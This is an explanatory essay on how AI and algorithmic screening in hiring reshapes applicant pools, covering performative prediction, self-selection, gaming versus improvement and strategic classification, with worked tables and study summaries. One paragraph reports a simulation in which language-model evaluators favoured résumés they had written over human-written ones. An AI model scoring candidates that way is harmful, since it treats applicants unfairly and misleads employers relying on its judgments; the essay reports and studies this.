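# How AI selection systems change the populations they assess

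## How selection systems change their applicants

Employers, universities and immigration authorities often receive far more applications than they can accept, and many narrow the field with a standard procedure, such as a points table, an entrance exam, a keyword filter for résumés, or a machine-learning model trained on the records of past applicants. These procedures also change how people behave. Some who expect to fail never apply, some rewrite their applications to fit the criteria, and some spend two years earning the degree that the criteria reward. This year's procedure therefore partly shapes next year's applicants, so a good result on past applicants is weaker evidence of how well the procedure will work on future ones than it seems.

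Machine-learning researchers call this feedback performative prediction. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) introduced the term in *Performative Prediction* to describe predictions that influence the outcome being predicted. Their simplest example is a bank that estimates that a customer has a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They describe the feedback with a function called the distribution map, which gives the population that results from deploying each model.

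### Gatekeepers and what they measure

A gatekeeper is a rule or model that decides which applicants go forward to a job, a place or a visa. Most gatekeepers give each application a numerical score and pass everyone whose score reaches a fixed cutoff. Passing does not always mean getting the job. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examines a hiring system that runs on algorithms from the company pymetrics, where a recommendation only puts an applicant among those a human recruiter will consider.

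The applicant pool is the people who apply, not everyone who could. The outcome is what the gatekeeper tries to predict, such as later job performance, grades or earnings. Nobody can observe the outcome at the time of application, so the score has to be based on things that were associated with good outcomes in the past, such as exam marks, years of experience and the wording of a CV. A "qualified" applicant is one who would do well enough if accepted. This definition keeps the arithmetic short, but it is a simplification because performance comes in degrees and depends on the job.

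Three proportions describe how well a gatekeeper sorts applicants. The base rate is the share of a group that is qualified before any screening. Precision is the share of those the gatekeeper passes who are qualified. Accuracy is the share of all applicants whom the gatekeeper sorts correctly, by passing the qualified and rejecting the rest. Precision depends heavily on the base rate. If a gatekeeper passes 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of the others, its precision is 31% when 10% of the pool is qualified and 90% when 70% is.

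Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), collected evidence on AI selection systems from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. The ICO's *Key findings* describes tools that score and rank CVs, written answers and behavioural games early in the process, before applicants deal with a person. One company receives about 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate roles and asks everyone who meets the basic requirements to complete a personality assessment. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* reports that many of the employers probably rely on decisions made without meaningful human involvement. All the employers volunteered to take part, so the evidence shows how the tools work but not how widely they are used.

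Estimates of that rate are rough. SHRM, an American association of human-resources professionals, surveyed fewer than 2,000 of them in December 2025 and found that 27% of their organisations used AI in recruiting. That figure includes writing job adverts and scheduling interviews, although SHRM lists screening and matching résumés among the most common uses. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper based on a nationally representative survey, reports that 18% of firms used AI in any business function between November 2025 and January 2026. That is a rough ceiling for AI screening across all American firms. SHRM's figure is probably higher, even though recruiting is only one business function, because SHRM surveyed only people who work in HR, while the Census survey also covers firms too small to have an HR department. Large firms use AI more and presumably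 receive more applications, so the share of applications screened by AI is likely higher than the share of firms that use it for screening.

### Three ways applicants respond

People can respond to a gatekeeper before it assesses them by choosing whether to apply, which is called self-selection. Applying takes time and sometimes money, and a person who expects to miss the cutoff, or who dislikes the procedure, may not bother. Koren (2024), reviewed in *Better Together* (2025), found that adding a screening gatekeeper changes both who applies and who completes the application. Self-selection can also lead people to apply more. In the pymetrics study, researchers simulated what would have happened if each sampled applicant had applied to every position that the company's algorithms screen. Even the least successful applicant would have received recommendations from 52 models, 11% of the total.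 But on the researchers' assumptions about how people choose jobs, an applicant has to try at least 25 positions to be nearly sure of one recommendation. Someone who understood those odds and had the time would apply more widely than before.

Another response is to change the application. The applicant copies phrases from the job advert, takes a coaching course for the test or claims a skill that looks useful. *Better Together* cites survey evidence that a majority of applicants admit to claiming in-demand skills they lack. Such a change is gaming if it raises a person's score without changing their true qualification. This definition doesn't imply wrongdoing. A capable engineer who tidies up a clumsy CV is also gaming, even if the higher score is more accurate.

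AI screening can also give applicants a reason to write their résumés with the model that will assess them, if they know that it favours its own writing. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), researchers simulated hiring in 24 occupations, with 30 runs for each. In each run, a language model chose four candidates to interview from ten résumés, five written by people and five by the model itself. An unbiased evaluator would choose two of each on average. Averaged over three language models from 2024, the evaluator chose more of its own résumés than human-written ones in every occupation. The researchers warn that over repeated rounds of hiring, one model's style could become entrenched in applicant pools. They did not simulate applicants' reactions, so this remains a conjecture.

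Finally, people can improve, which raises both their score and their true qualification. They learn the language, finish the degree or get two more years of experience, and become better at the job. From the outside, improvement can look just like gaming. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a model that predicts how well a student will do from the number of books in the household, and a family that buys books after finding this out. The purchase is gaming if the books stay on the shelf but may well be improvement if the child reads them, and the model receives the same number in both cases.

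### One screener, four applicant pools

An invented example shows how much these responses matter. There are 1,000 possible applicants, 400 of them qualified, and a firm's screener passes 80% of the qualified and 20% of the rest. If no one responds to the screener, everyone applies as they are. In the gaming case, 150 unqualified people learn to present themselves well enough that the screener passes 80% of them too. In the improvement case, the same 150 people become qualified by learning the skills. In the withdrawal case, 100 qualified people decide not to apply.

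| Case | Applicants (qualified) | Qualified who pass | Unqualified who pass | Total who pass | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No response | 1,000 (400) | 320 | 120 | 440 | 73% | 80% |
| Gaming | 1,000 (400) | 320 | 210 | 530 | 60% | 71% |
| Improvement | 1,000 (550) | 440 | 90 | 530 | 83% | 80% |
| Withdrawal | 900 (300) | 240 | 120 | 360 | 67% | 80% |

In the gaming row, for example, 150 of the 600 unqualified people now have an 80% chance of passing, so 120 of them pass. The other 450 still have a 20% chance, so 90 of them pass, for a total of 210. The screener correctly passes 320 qualified people and correctly rejects 390 unqualified people, so its accuracy is 710 out of 1,000.

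Gaming and improvement both raise the number of applicants who pass from 440 to 530, so a firm that watches only its pass count can't tell them apart. Under gaming, the extra 90 people are all unqualified, while under improvement 120 more qualified people and 30 fewer unqualified people pass. The two differ in the link between score and outcome. Under gaming, the screener passes 35% of unqualified applicants, up from 20%. Under improvement, the pool changes but the screener treats qualified and unqualified people as before. To find out which has happened, the firm has to see how people turn out later, and it can normally do that only for those it took on.

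Accuracy is no better a guide. It stays at 80% whether the firm gets 240, 320 or 440 qualified people, because this screener misjudges 20% of the qualified and 20% of the unqualified, so the mix of the two doesn't affect its overall error. Unequal error rates can make matters worse. A stricter screener that passed 70% of the qualified and 10% of the rest would start at 82% accuracy. Its accuracy would fall to 79% when 150 people improved and rise to 83% when 100 qualified people stayed away, because it is right more often about unqualified applicants than about qualified ones. A team that tuned its system for accuracy alone would therefore count the loss of qualified applicants as an improvement.

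Precision does better in the table because it moves in the right direction each time, but it can still miss withdrawal. If 100 qualified and 150 unqualified people stayed away, the pool would keep its base rate of 40% and the original screener would keep its precision of 73%, but the firm would get 80 fewer qualified people.

### Drift, Goodhart, Campbell and Lucas

This feedback overlaps with several older ideas and is most often confused with ordinary change in the data. Applicant pools shift for many reasons unrelated to the gatekeeper. For example, a factory closes and its experienced staff look for work at once, or a recession sends graduates back to university. Machine-learning engineers call any change in the data over time concept drift. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) divides it into performative drift, which the deployed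 model causes, and intrinsic drift, which comes from any other source. Both can happen at once, and standard drift detectors cannot distinguish between them.

Their own test has the system assign predictions by a fixed, arbitrary pattern for a while instead of using its model, then swap the pattern over and repeat. If cases of a given type become more common when they receive the favourable prediction, the predictions are driving the change. The method did well on simulated data and on datasets to which the researchers had added feedback themselves, though it raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs. The drawback for a hiring system is that some applicants would pass or fail by an arbitrary pattern for as long as the test ran.

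The British economist Charles Goodhart formulated Goodhart's law in the 1970s while writing about monetary policy. Its popular wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Applied to a gatekeeper, it describes the gaming row of the table. In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) study prediction models whose training data are clean but whose inputs people later manipulate at a known cost, and they show that some standard ways of fitting a model then produce biased predictions. The law fits the other rows less well because when people improve or withdraw, the pool changes but the score can remain as good a measure as before. Kehrenberg and colleagues make a related point with a navigation app. If drivers all follow the predicted fastest route, they will jam it without trying to manipulate anything.

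The American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed a similar law in the same decade, with school tests among his examples. He held that the more heavily officials rely on a quantitative indicator for decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it was meant to monitor. The claim about distorting the process goes beyond Goodhart's law. If pupils spend a year on test drills instead of the subject, their scores become less informative and they also learn less. In the table's terms, gaming would then lower both the base rate and the precision, which happens in none of the four rows.

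The Lucas critique is Robert Lucas's 1976 argument in macroeconomics that economists cannot predict the effect of a new policy from statistical relations estimated under an old one, because people adjust their decisions to the new policy and this changes the relations. A firm has the same problem when it trains a screener on applicants from before it had one, because later applicants adjust to the screener.

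The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a forecast published with enough authority would change the economic activity it described and so invalidate itself. The survey identifies two differences between this tradition and the machine-learning work that matter for gatekeepers. Economic forecasters worried about one central forecast for a whole economy, whereas a screening model makes a separate prediction about each person and its effect is the sum of many individual reactions. In the earlier theory, only the outcome responded to the forecast, while applicants can change their features, their outcomes or both. Lucas's remedy was for economists to model people's aims and constraints directly, so that they could work out how behaviour would change under an untried policy, whereas the distribution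 map of Perdomo and colleagues records which population each model brings about and leaves open why people respond as they do.

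## Who applies and who stays away

*Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* (Horowitz, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) models how people decide whether to apply for a job, based on what they stand to gain. In the model, a firm hires in two steps. A screener first sorts the applications. Everyone who passes then takes a test, such as a trial period, that reveals without error whether they are qualified, and the firm hires those who are.

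To take the test, an applicant must spend time, travel or lose earnings. This burden is c, a number between 0 and 1, on a scale where the job is worth 1 to the applicant. Applicants don't know whether they are qualified or whether the screener will pass them, but they know its precision for their group because the firm or an outside auditor publishes it. A group is a set of people who share a recorded trait, such as an occupation.

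### The application rule

An applicant who passes the screener gains 1 − c if qualified and loses c if not. A rejected applicant gains and loses nothing. The average gain from applying is therefore the share of the group that passes, multiplied by (precision − c), so a group applies when the screener's precision for that group is at least c. The share that passes affects the size of the gain but not its sign, so even a screener that passes one person in a hundred deters nobody as long as its precision stays above c.

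This holds only because applying takes no time, effort or money in the model. Real applications usually take some. If what they take is worth k to the applicant, the average gain has to be at least k, and a low chance of passing can then keep people away even when precision is high.

Firms mostly train screeners for accuracy, so Horowitz and colleagues work out what a given accuracy implies about whether a group with base rate μ applies. The group stays away if accuracy is below 1 − μ × max(1, 1/c − 1), and it applies if accuracy is at least 1 − μ × min(1, 1/c − 1). With c = 0.6, the term 1/c − 1 is two thirds, so the bounds are 1 − μ and 1 − 2μ/3. A group with a base rate of 0.3 then stays away if accuracy is below 70% and applies if it is at least 80%.

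In a group of 100 people, 30 of them qualified, a screener with accuracy below 70% makes more than 30 errors. That can happen only if it passes more unqualified people than qualified ones, so its precision is under 50%. If it makes 20 errors or fewer, its precision is at least 60%, with the minimum reached when it passes all 30 qualified people and 20 others.

Accuracy between 70% and 80% doesn't determine whether the group applies. For example, two screeners could each classify 75 of the 100 people correctly. A strict one passes 10 qualified and 5 unqualified people, so its precision is 67% and the group applies. A lenient one passes all 30 qualified people and 25 unqualified people, so its precision is 55% and the group stays away. The strict screener attracts the group even though it rejects two thirds of the qualified members, because it rarely sends anyone to a test they will fail.

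With a base rate of 0.6, the bounds are 40% and 60%. A firm that passed everyone in such a group would have an accuracy and a precision of 60%, so the group applies under any screener that does better than having no screener. Horowitz and colleagues also show that a group with a base rate of at least c applies at every cutoff if its scores meet a mild condition: people above any cutoff are at least as likely to be qualified as people exactly at it. Raising the cutoff then never lowers precision, so a stricter cutoff can attract groups with low base rates but never deters any group.

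### The firm's power over its pool

A firm that understands the rule can decide which groups apply. Suppose its model can raise or lower the score of everyone in a group by a fixed amount. Horowitz and colleagues prove that the screener with the highest accuracy on actual applicants then attracts at most one of the groups whose base rates are below c, namely the one whose members it can classify most accurately. The firm keeps the others away by lowering their scores so much that applying is not worthwhile for them. The job advert does not exclude these groups, and the firm need not intend to keep them away, since this follows from maximising accuracy on the people who apply.

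One experiment tested this with simulated applicants and a standard dataset of real adults in four racial groups, with c = 0.7. When the screener was trained conventionally, an average of three groups applied, and it was 85% accurate on those applicants. When it was trained to anticipate self-selection, its accuracy rose to 91%, but an average of only 1.1 groups applied. An auditor who looked only at applicants might find such a system fair, because the groups it would have treated badly are missing from the data.

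The researchers propose limiting this power with an independence criterion, which fairness researchers call statistical parity. It requires the screener to pass the same share of every group, counted over the whole population, not just applicants. By their calculation, a group's precision then equals the overall precision multiplied by the ratio of the group's base rate to the overall base rate. With an overall precision of 75% and an overall base rate of 0.4, a group with a base rate of 0.3 would have a precision of 56%. Groups would join in order of their base rates, highest first, and the firm could choose only how far down that order to go.

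But equal pass rates alone do not guarantee that order. A screener could pass 30 people from each of two groups of 100. In the first group, 50 people are qualified, but only 15 of the 30 who pass are. In the second, 40 people are qualified, including all 30 who pass. With c = 0.6, only the second group applies, although it has the lower base rate. The calculation also assumes that the screener finds the same proportion of the qualified people in each group. In the simulations, a penalty for unequal pass rates usually brought the ranking of groups by precision closer to the ranking by base rate, but the match was far from complete.

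The other proposal is a subsidy. A government or charity that wants a group to apply could cover part of the cost of its members' tests. If c is 0.6 and a group's base rate is 0.3, a subsidy of half the cost is enough for the group to apply at every cutoff, provided its scores meet the mild condition above. Without a subsidy, qualified people lose out. Horowitz and colleagues found that greater accuracy within the applicant pool often came with more qualified people staying away, and that statistical parity did not prevent this. They also assume that applicants are plentiful enough for the firm not to mind losing some, which would not be true of a hospital short of nurses.

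### When an extra stage helps

In that model, people know no more about themselves than their group's statistics reveal. Moran Koren, one of its four authors, drops this assumption in *The Gatekeeper Effect* (2024). There, each candidate has a private hunch about how well they fit the job, and the final test is imperfect, so some poor fits pass it. Koren asks what happens when a firm that already has such a test puts a gatekeeper in front of it.

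A candidate with a weak hunch would normally stay away to avoid the cost of the test. With a gatekeeper, that candidate pays for the test only after a favourable first verdict, so applying is safer. A more accurate gatekeeper leads people to apply on weaker hunches. The firm gains only if the gatekeeper's filtering outweighs its mistakes and the weaker pool of applicants.

In one of Koren's examples, the test costs 0.4 and poor fits pass it 60% of the time. The formulas give the results below for 1,000 candidates, half of them good fits. A decision counts as correct if a good fit gets the job or a poor fit does not.

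| Gatekeeper | Good fits who apply | Poor fits who apply | Good fits hired | Poor fits hired | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 490 | 367 | 490 | 220 | 77% |
| 60% accurate | 495 | 405 | 297 | 97 | 70% |
| 90% accurate | 500 | 482 | 450 | 29 | 92% |

Adding the 60% accurate gatekeeper makes hiring worse, because it turns away 198 good fits. The 90% accurate one attracts even more poor fits, but it stops nearly all of them. Koren proves that a sufficiently accurate gatekeeper always helps, and also shows when one that is barely better than a coin toss does. Such a gatekeeper roughly halves both good and bad hires, so it raises the number of correct decisions only if the firm would otherwise hire more poor fits than good ones. If only 100 of the 1,000 candidates were good fits, the firm alone would hire 64 of them and 86 poor fits. A coin toss would then increase the number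 of correct decisions, but it would leave half the posts empty, which few employers would want.

In Koren's model, good candidates stay away when the gatekeeper judges some people less accurately than others. Two candidates, Alice and Bob, compete for one job, and the gatekeeper has learned from more people like Bob. Bob applies even when he is less sure he is suitable, because the gatekeeper is more likely to screen him out if he isn't. Alice has less of this protection and faces a rival who nearly always applies, so she applies only when she is more confident. If people like Alice apply less, the gatekeeper has less data on them and its accuracy gap can grow. Koren finds that preferring Alice when both candidates turn out equally suitable can raise the chance of hiring the best available person, while preferring her regardless of fit lowers it.

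The result also depends on when applicants pay. In Alonso's (2014) model in *Recruitment and Selection in Organizations*, they pay when they apply, before the firm has examined them. A more informative interview then discourages applications when the average quality of the pool is high or low, and can encourage them when it is in between. If the pool is strong, a firm with a noisy interview assumes most applicants are good enough to hire, and a more informative interview makes it less likely to hire the weakest of them. Alonso concludes that a firm with a strong or weak pool would never adopt a perfectly informative interview, even if it were free.

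### Whether applicants know their odds

Real applicants mostly have to guess their chances, whereas in all these models they can work them out. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, showed 606 people with suitable skills a job advert and a hypothetical invitation to either a live online interview or a recorded one, in which the applicant answers set questions alone. Participants guessed what share of applicants had received the same invitation and were rewarded for accuracy. The average guess was 21% for the live interview and 35% for the recorded one. In the paper's field experiment with the same jobs, the true shares were 3% and 77%.

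The comparison is a little unfair because the experimental design, not an employer's needs, set those shares. But an applicant to an ordinary firm has no better information. People rated their likelihood of doing the interview at 8.5 out of 10 when told that 3% of applicants had received an invitation, and at 6.5 when told that 75% had. So people say they would respond to selectivity as the application rule suggests, but they start from poor estimates. They also rated recorded interviews as less fair, and this predicted reluctance even after the researchers controlled for beliefs about competition. A firm that published its precision for each group would probably change who applies, since applicants otherwise have to rely on their impressions, including impressions of AI.

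### Field experiments

In *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024) measured the effect of such impressions directly. They advertised a real web-developer job in the United States and invited all 726 people who expressed interest to answer five written interview questions. The invitations differed only in whether they said AI software or a hiring team would evaluate the answers.

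| Who would evaluate the answers | Women who completed | Men who completed |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring team | 52% | 60% |
| AI software | 69% | 48% |

The share of women among those who finished rose from 22% to 29%, with no systematic change in applicants' qualifications. In a separate survey of 129 people in the American tech workforce, women expected more bias from human evaluators than from AI, while men expected about the same from both. Both women and men expected more competitors when a firm used AI. Only about 170 women took part in the experiment, so the 18-point rise among them is uncertain. With a standard error of 8 points, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 33 points.

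The same pattern did not appear in the larger experiment by Avery, Ip and colleagues. They advertised three tech jobs in 2024, received 3,296 applications and randomly assigned applicants to different next steps. Of those who only had to click a link to confirm their interest, 85% did so, compared with 68% of the 94 people invited to a live interview and 40% of those asked to record one. Completion of the recorded interview was 3 points lower when applicants were told that AI, rather than a human, would assess it, but this difference could easily be chance. Men and women did not respond differently to the versions of the recorded interview, though women were 5 points less likely than men to complete one of any kind.

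The recorded interview lost many of the strongest applicants too. Among people whose CVs scored in the top 10%, 92% confirmed their interest when that took only a click, while 44% completed a recorded interview. The whole pool shrank by almost the same proportion, so the extra stage roughly halved the number of good candidates and barely changed their share. *Better Together* reports even heavier losses. All 4,323 applicants for four jobs were invited to an AI interview lasting 30 to 40 minutes, and 1,108 completed it. The paper suggests that finishing may reveal a stronger preference for the job, which would make those who remain more valuable in a way that CV scores don't capture.

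These losses don't contradict Koren, because Koren's candidates take on a burden only after passing the gatekeeper, whereas a recorded interview burdens candidates before they are judged.

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested replacing human interviewers with an AI voice agent at a recruitment company that received 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. People who passed an initial screening were randomly assigned to a human interviewer, the AI or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, and they had expected the AI to do worse. Of those assigned to a human interviewer, 8.7% received an offer, compared with 9.7% of those assigned to the AI. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to be in it a month later.

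Only 5% of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to speak to an AI, and another 7% of calls had technical problems. The offer rates cover everyone assigned to each group, so the AI group's higher rate already accounts for these losses. A later version of Jabarian and Henkel (2026) adds that the people hired were no less productive. All these applicants had already applied and were expecting an interview, so the experiment can't show how many would have stayed away from a firm known for AI interviews. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment research, cautions against generalising from one provider, one labour market and one type of job.

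When applicants in the experiment could choose between an AI and a human, 78% picked the AI, and they had lower language and analytical test scores than those who picked a human. The choice therefore gives the firm information about applicants. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* summarises a model that Brian Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi built on data from this experiment. In the model, if the firm ignores the choice, applicants gain and the firm hires more poor matches. If it uses the choice as evidence, the firm and the strongest applicants gain, while weaker applicants do worse than under random assignment, even when everyone understands what the choice indicates.

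### Cheap applications and larger pools

Added interviews make applying harder, but writing tools have made it much easier. Recruiters now process about 291 applications per hire, up from roughly 100 in early 2021, according to a recruiting firm's figures reported by Axios (2026). *The AI trust tipping point*, by the recruitment software company Greenhouse, also puts applications per role at nearly three times the 2021 level. Greenhouse's chief executive told Fortune (2026) about tools that cost about $20 and apply automatically to as many jobs as the buyer likes. In a survey of 590 job seekers reported by HRO Today, 80% used AI in their search and 86% said it had let them send more applications a week.

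AI is probably not the only cause, because applications per hire also rise when firms hire fewer people. Applications are also spread unevenly across companies. Greenhouse's customers receive an average of about 254 applications per job, but its chief executive says in an interview for *For every 10 jobs, there are 2,539 applicants* (Royle, 2026) that most applicants are pursuing the same famous companies.

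The effect of a larger pool on precision depends on who the new applicants are and whether the firm moves its cutoff. Suppose a job used to attract 100 applicants, 40 of them qualified, and the screener passes 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the rest. The job now attracts 290. The table compares a firm that keeps its old cutoff with one that still has time to interview only 44 people and so raises its cutoff. The calculation for the second firm assumes that the scores of qualified and unqualified applicants follow bell curves of equal width.

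| Applicants | Qualified | Pass at old cutoff | Precision at old cutoff | Precision with 44 places | Qualified people rejected with 44 places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 100 | 40 | 44 | 73% | 73% | 8 |
| 290, newcomers like the original pool | 116 | 128 | 73% | 92% | 75 |
| 290, one newcomer in ten qualified | 59 | 93 | 51% | 71% | 28 |
| 290, no newcomer qualified | 40 | 82 | 39% | 55% | 16 |

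A firm that keeps its cutoff is likely to see precision fall, because a tool that applies everywhere will mostly add people who would have chosen not to apply. A firm that fills a fixed number of places can do better because it picks from a longer list. If one newcomer in ten is qualified, the second firm's precision hardly changes. These figures are based on a screener that separates qualified from unqualified applicants as well as before, but AI-written applications may also weaken that ability.

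Applicants are worse off in every case. With 44 places, a qualified person's chance of passing falls from 80% to between 35% and 61%. That gives people a reason to send out more applications, so every firm receives even more. A recorded interview would reduce the number of applications by making each one take more effort, but if people dropped out as they did in the experiment by Avery, Ip and colleagues, the number of applicants would fall from 290 to about 140, with nearly the same proportion qualified.

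## Polishing an application and becoming better qualified

People who have decided to apply can still change what the gatekeeper sees of them. Researchers call the study of these changes strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game with two moves. The gatekeeper publishes its rule, knowing how much effort or money applicants would need to change the facts it scores. Applicants then read the rule and change those facts if passing is worth more to them than the effort or money required. The gatekeeper wants to judge people as they were before they changed anything, so the model treats every change as gaming.

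### A price for each point

Suppose that people with a true score of 60 or more are qualified, that passing is worth 1 to an applicant, and that each point added to their score takes time or money worth 0.1. Nobody adds more than 10 points, because 11 would take more than passing is worth. If the cutoff is 60, everyone with a true score of 50 or more can reach it. If the cutoff is 70, only people with a true score of 60 or more can, so the gatekeeper passes exactly the qualified people. But those with true scores from 60 to 69 now have to spend time or money to pass, even though they were already qualified.

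The table shows this calculation for 1,000 applicants, ten at each whole score from 0 to 99. Spending is measured in units equal to the value of one pass.

| Cutoff | Lowest true score that passes | Qualified who pass | Unqualified who pass | Spending by the qualified | Spending by the unqualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 | 400 | 100 | 0 | 55 |
| 65 | 55 | 400 | 50 | 15 | 40 |
| 70 | 60 | 400 | 0 | 55 | 0 |

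Applicants' total effort is 55 at every cutoff. A stricter cutoff shifts effort from unqualified people trying to get in to qualified people trying not to lose their place.

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) measures this harm by the social burden, the average amount a qualified person has to spend to pass. In the table it rises from 0 to 0.04 and then to 0.14. The paper proves that if scores that go with better outcomes cost more to reach, the social burden always rises when a gatekeeper becomes more accurate by allowing for gaming. The gatekeeper therefore has to choose a cutoff between 60 and 70, and stopping partway can make sense. Going from 60 to 65 keeps out 50 unqualified people and costs the qualified 15. Going to 70 keeps out another 50 and costs the qualified 40 more. A firm with a good interview after the screener might prefer to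 catch those last 50 in the interview.

The table follows Milli and colleagues in assuming that someone with a true score of exactly 60 will spend as much as a pass is worth to get one. Hardt and colleagues assume that this person won't, in which case the best cutoff is slightly below 70.

In practice, a gatekeeper has to learn from past examples who is qualified. Hardt and colleagues show that it can still come close to the best possible rule if the cost of a change is the price of the new position minus the price of the old one, as in this example. They tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using a rough estimate of what it costs spammers to alter a message. It beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming and the cost estimate was wrong. They also prove that when costs can take any form, finding a nearly optimal rule can be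 computationally infeasible.

### When points cost some people more

So far we have assumed that everyone finds it equally hard to raise their score, but it is easier for a person who can afford a coach or has a friend inside the firm. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) studies two groups that must meet the same cutoff, where one group can raise its scores more easily than the other. The paper assumes a single cutoff because a gatekeeper can rarely set one for each group, especially when the law protects the trait that divides them.

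Suppose a second group of 1,000 people has the same spread of true scores but pays 0.2 for each added point, so its members will buy at most 5 points. At a cutoff of 70, those with true scores of 60 to 64 are rejected even though they are qualified.

| Cutoff | Low-cost group passes from | High-cost group passes from | Unqualified people who pass | Qualified people shut out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
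| 60 | 50 | 55 | 150 | 0 |
| 65 | 55 | 60 | 50 | 0 |
| 67 | 57 | 62 | 30 | 20 |
| 70 | 60 | 65 | 0 | 50 |

The formula from Hu and colleagues puts every sensible cutoff in this example between 65 and 70. A lower cutoff would admit more unqualified people without helping anyone who is qualified. Within that range, every unqualified person who passes belongs to the low-cost group, and every qualified person shut out belongs to the high-cost group. The gatekeeper makes 50 mistakes at any cutoff in the range, so a team that looks only at accuracy has no reason to care which group bears them. The constant total depends on the evenly spread scores and the fixed price per point, but Hu and colleagues prove that the mistakes always favor the low-cost group.

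The burden on those who do pass is unequal too. By Milli and colleagues' measure, a qualified person in the high-cost group needs to spend 0.08 on average at a cutoff of 65 and 0.28 at 70. Both figures are twice those for the low-cost group, so the gap between the groups grows as the cutoff rises. Milli and colleagues show that a gap can also open when prices are equal, if the qualified members of one group start with lower scores. They found that pattern in 301,536 American credit scores, where Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. Using an assumed price per point, which nobody measured, they show that a lender that raised its cutoff to resist gaming would widen the gap in burden between these borrowers.

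Hu and colleagues find cases in which an obvious remedy, subsidizing the high-cost group, leaves both groups worse off. This can happen in the example. Suppose the gatekeeper minds rejecting a qualified person slightly more than passing an unqualified one, so it sets the cutoff at 65. It then pays half of the high-cost group's expenses, which lowers their price to 0.1 a point, the same as everyone else's. A cutoff of 70 now sorts both groups perfectly, so the gatekeeper moves to it. A member of the high-cost group with a true score of 62 used to spend 0.6 to reach 65 and now spends 0.8 to reach 70. One with a true score of 67 used to pass without spending anything and now spends 0.3. In the low-cost group, people below 60 no longer pass, and those from 60 to 69 spend more. No applicant gains, but the gatekeeper does if making 50 fewer mistakes is worth more to it than the subsidy.

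*To Give or Not to Give?* (2025), which studies systems that withhold advice on how to improve, reaches a more hopeful result. A large enough subsidy that lowers the cost of acting on the advice, but not the cost of manipulation, shrinks the gap between groups. Helping people pay for a language course can therefore have a quite different effect from helping them pay for a CV consultant.

### When the extra points are real

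In the cutoff example, the points applicants add to their scores are worthless to the gatekeeper. If each added point instead reflected something the applicant had learned, a cutoff of 60 would be right. The 100 people with scores of 50 to 59 would learn enough to reach 60, and the gatekeeper would pass 500 qualified people. With a cutoff of 70, those 100 people would give up because reaching it would not be worth it to them. A gatekeeper that raised the cutoff to prevent gaming would therefore discourage people it should want. Applicants raise their scores by the same amounts and for the same reasons in both versions, so, as in the four-case table earlier, the scores alone don't show which version is true.

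But a gatekeeper can influence which kind of effort people choose. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) models a person dividing a fixed amount of effort among several activities, when the evaluator sees only the results. Its main example is a teacher who grades students on a test and on homework. Students can raise both marks by studying, or they can cheat on the test or copy the homework from the internet.

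In a hypothetical course, an hour of study adds 2 points to both the test and homework marks, an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test mark, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework mark. If the two marks count equally, an hour of study raises the final grade by 2 points and an hour of cheating or copying raises it by 1.5, so students study. If the test counts for 80% of the grade, an hour of cheating raises the grade by 2.4 points, so students cheat. Studying is the best choice as long as neither mark counts for more than two thirds of the grade.

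No weighting helps if cheating and copying each add 5 points an hour. A student who spends half an hour on each then gains 2.5 points on both marks, more than an hour of study would add to either. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, in general, if people can get better results on everything the evaluator sees by switching effort from the desired activity to others, no reasonable rule (one under which a better result never hurts) will make them choose the desired activity. If they can't, a simple weighted sum is enough. An employer could apply this by combining two assessments that test the same skill but require different tricks to fake, such as a written test and a sample of work done under observation.

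To choose the weights, the employer has to know how each activity affects each result and the skill itself. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) shows why this is hard to learn. In its example, a software company's screener considers applicants' contributions to open-source projects, which are programs that volunteers write and share publicly. Good engineers contribute more, which may be because skill leads people to contribute or because contributing makes people skilled. Rewarding contributions gets the company better engineers if contributing builds skill, but otherwise it gets the same engineers with longer lists of contributions. The company's records of past applicants can look the same either way, so a model trained on them would give contributions the same weight.

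Miller and colleagues define the improvement a rule brings about as the average change in people's true outcomes when they respond to it. They prove that any method that reliably finds rules that bring about improvement could also be used to work out what causes what, so a company cannot avoid the causal question by choosing a cleverer algorithm. Common sense is an unreliable substitute. The evidence they cite suggests that rewarding employees for punctuality doesn't raise productivity, even though it sounds as if it would.

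A gatekeeper doesn't have to score only the causes of good performance to encourage people to improve. Miller and colleagues give a mathematical example in which a rule based entirely on an effect still leads people to improve, because working on the cause makes the effect easier to change. A good score in a coding exercise doesn't make anyone a better engineer, but if practising engineering is the easiest way to get a good score, the exercise encourages practice. Their definition of improvement uses averages, so a rule that leads 100 people to learn a skill and 900 merely to polish their CVs still counts as bringing about improvement.

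### Trusting gameable data less

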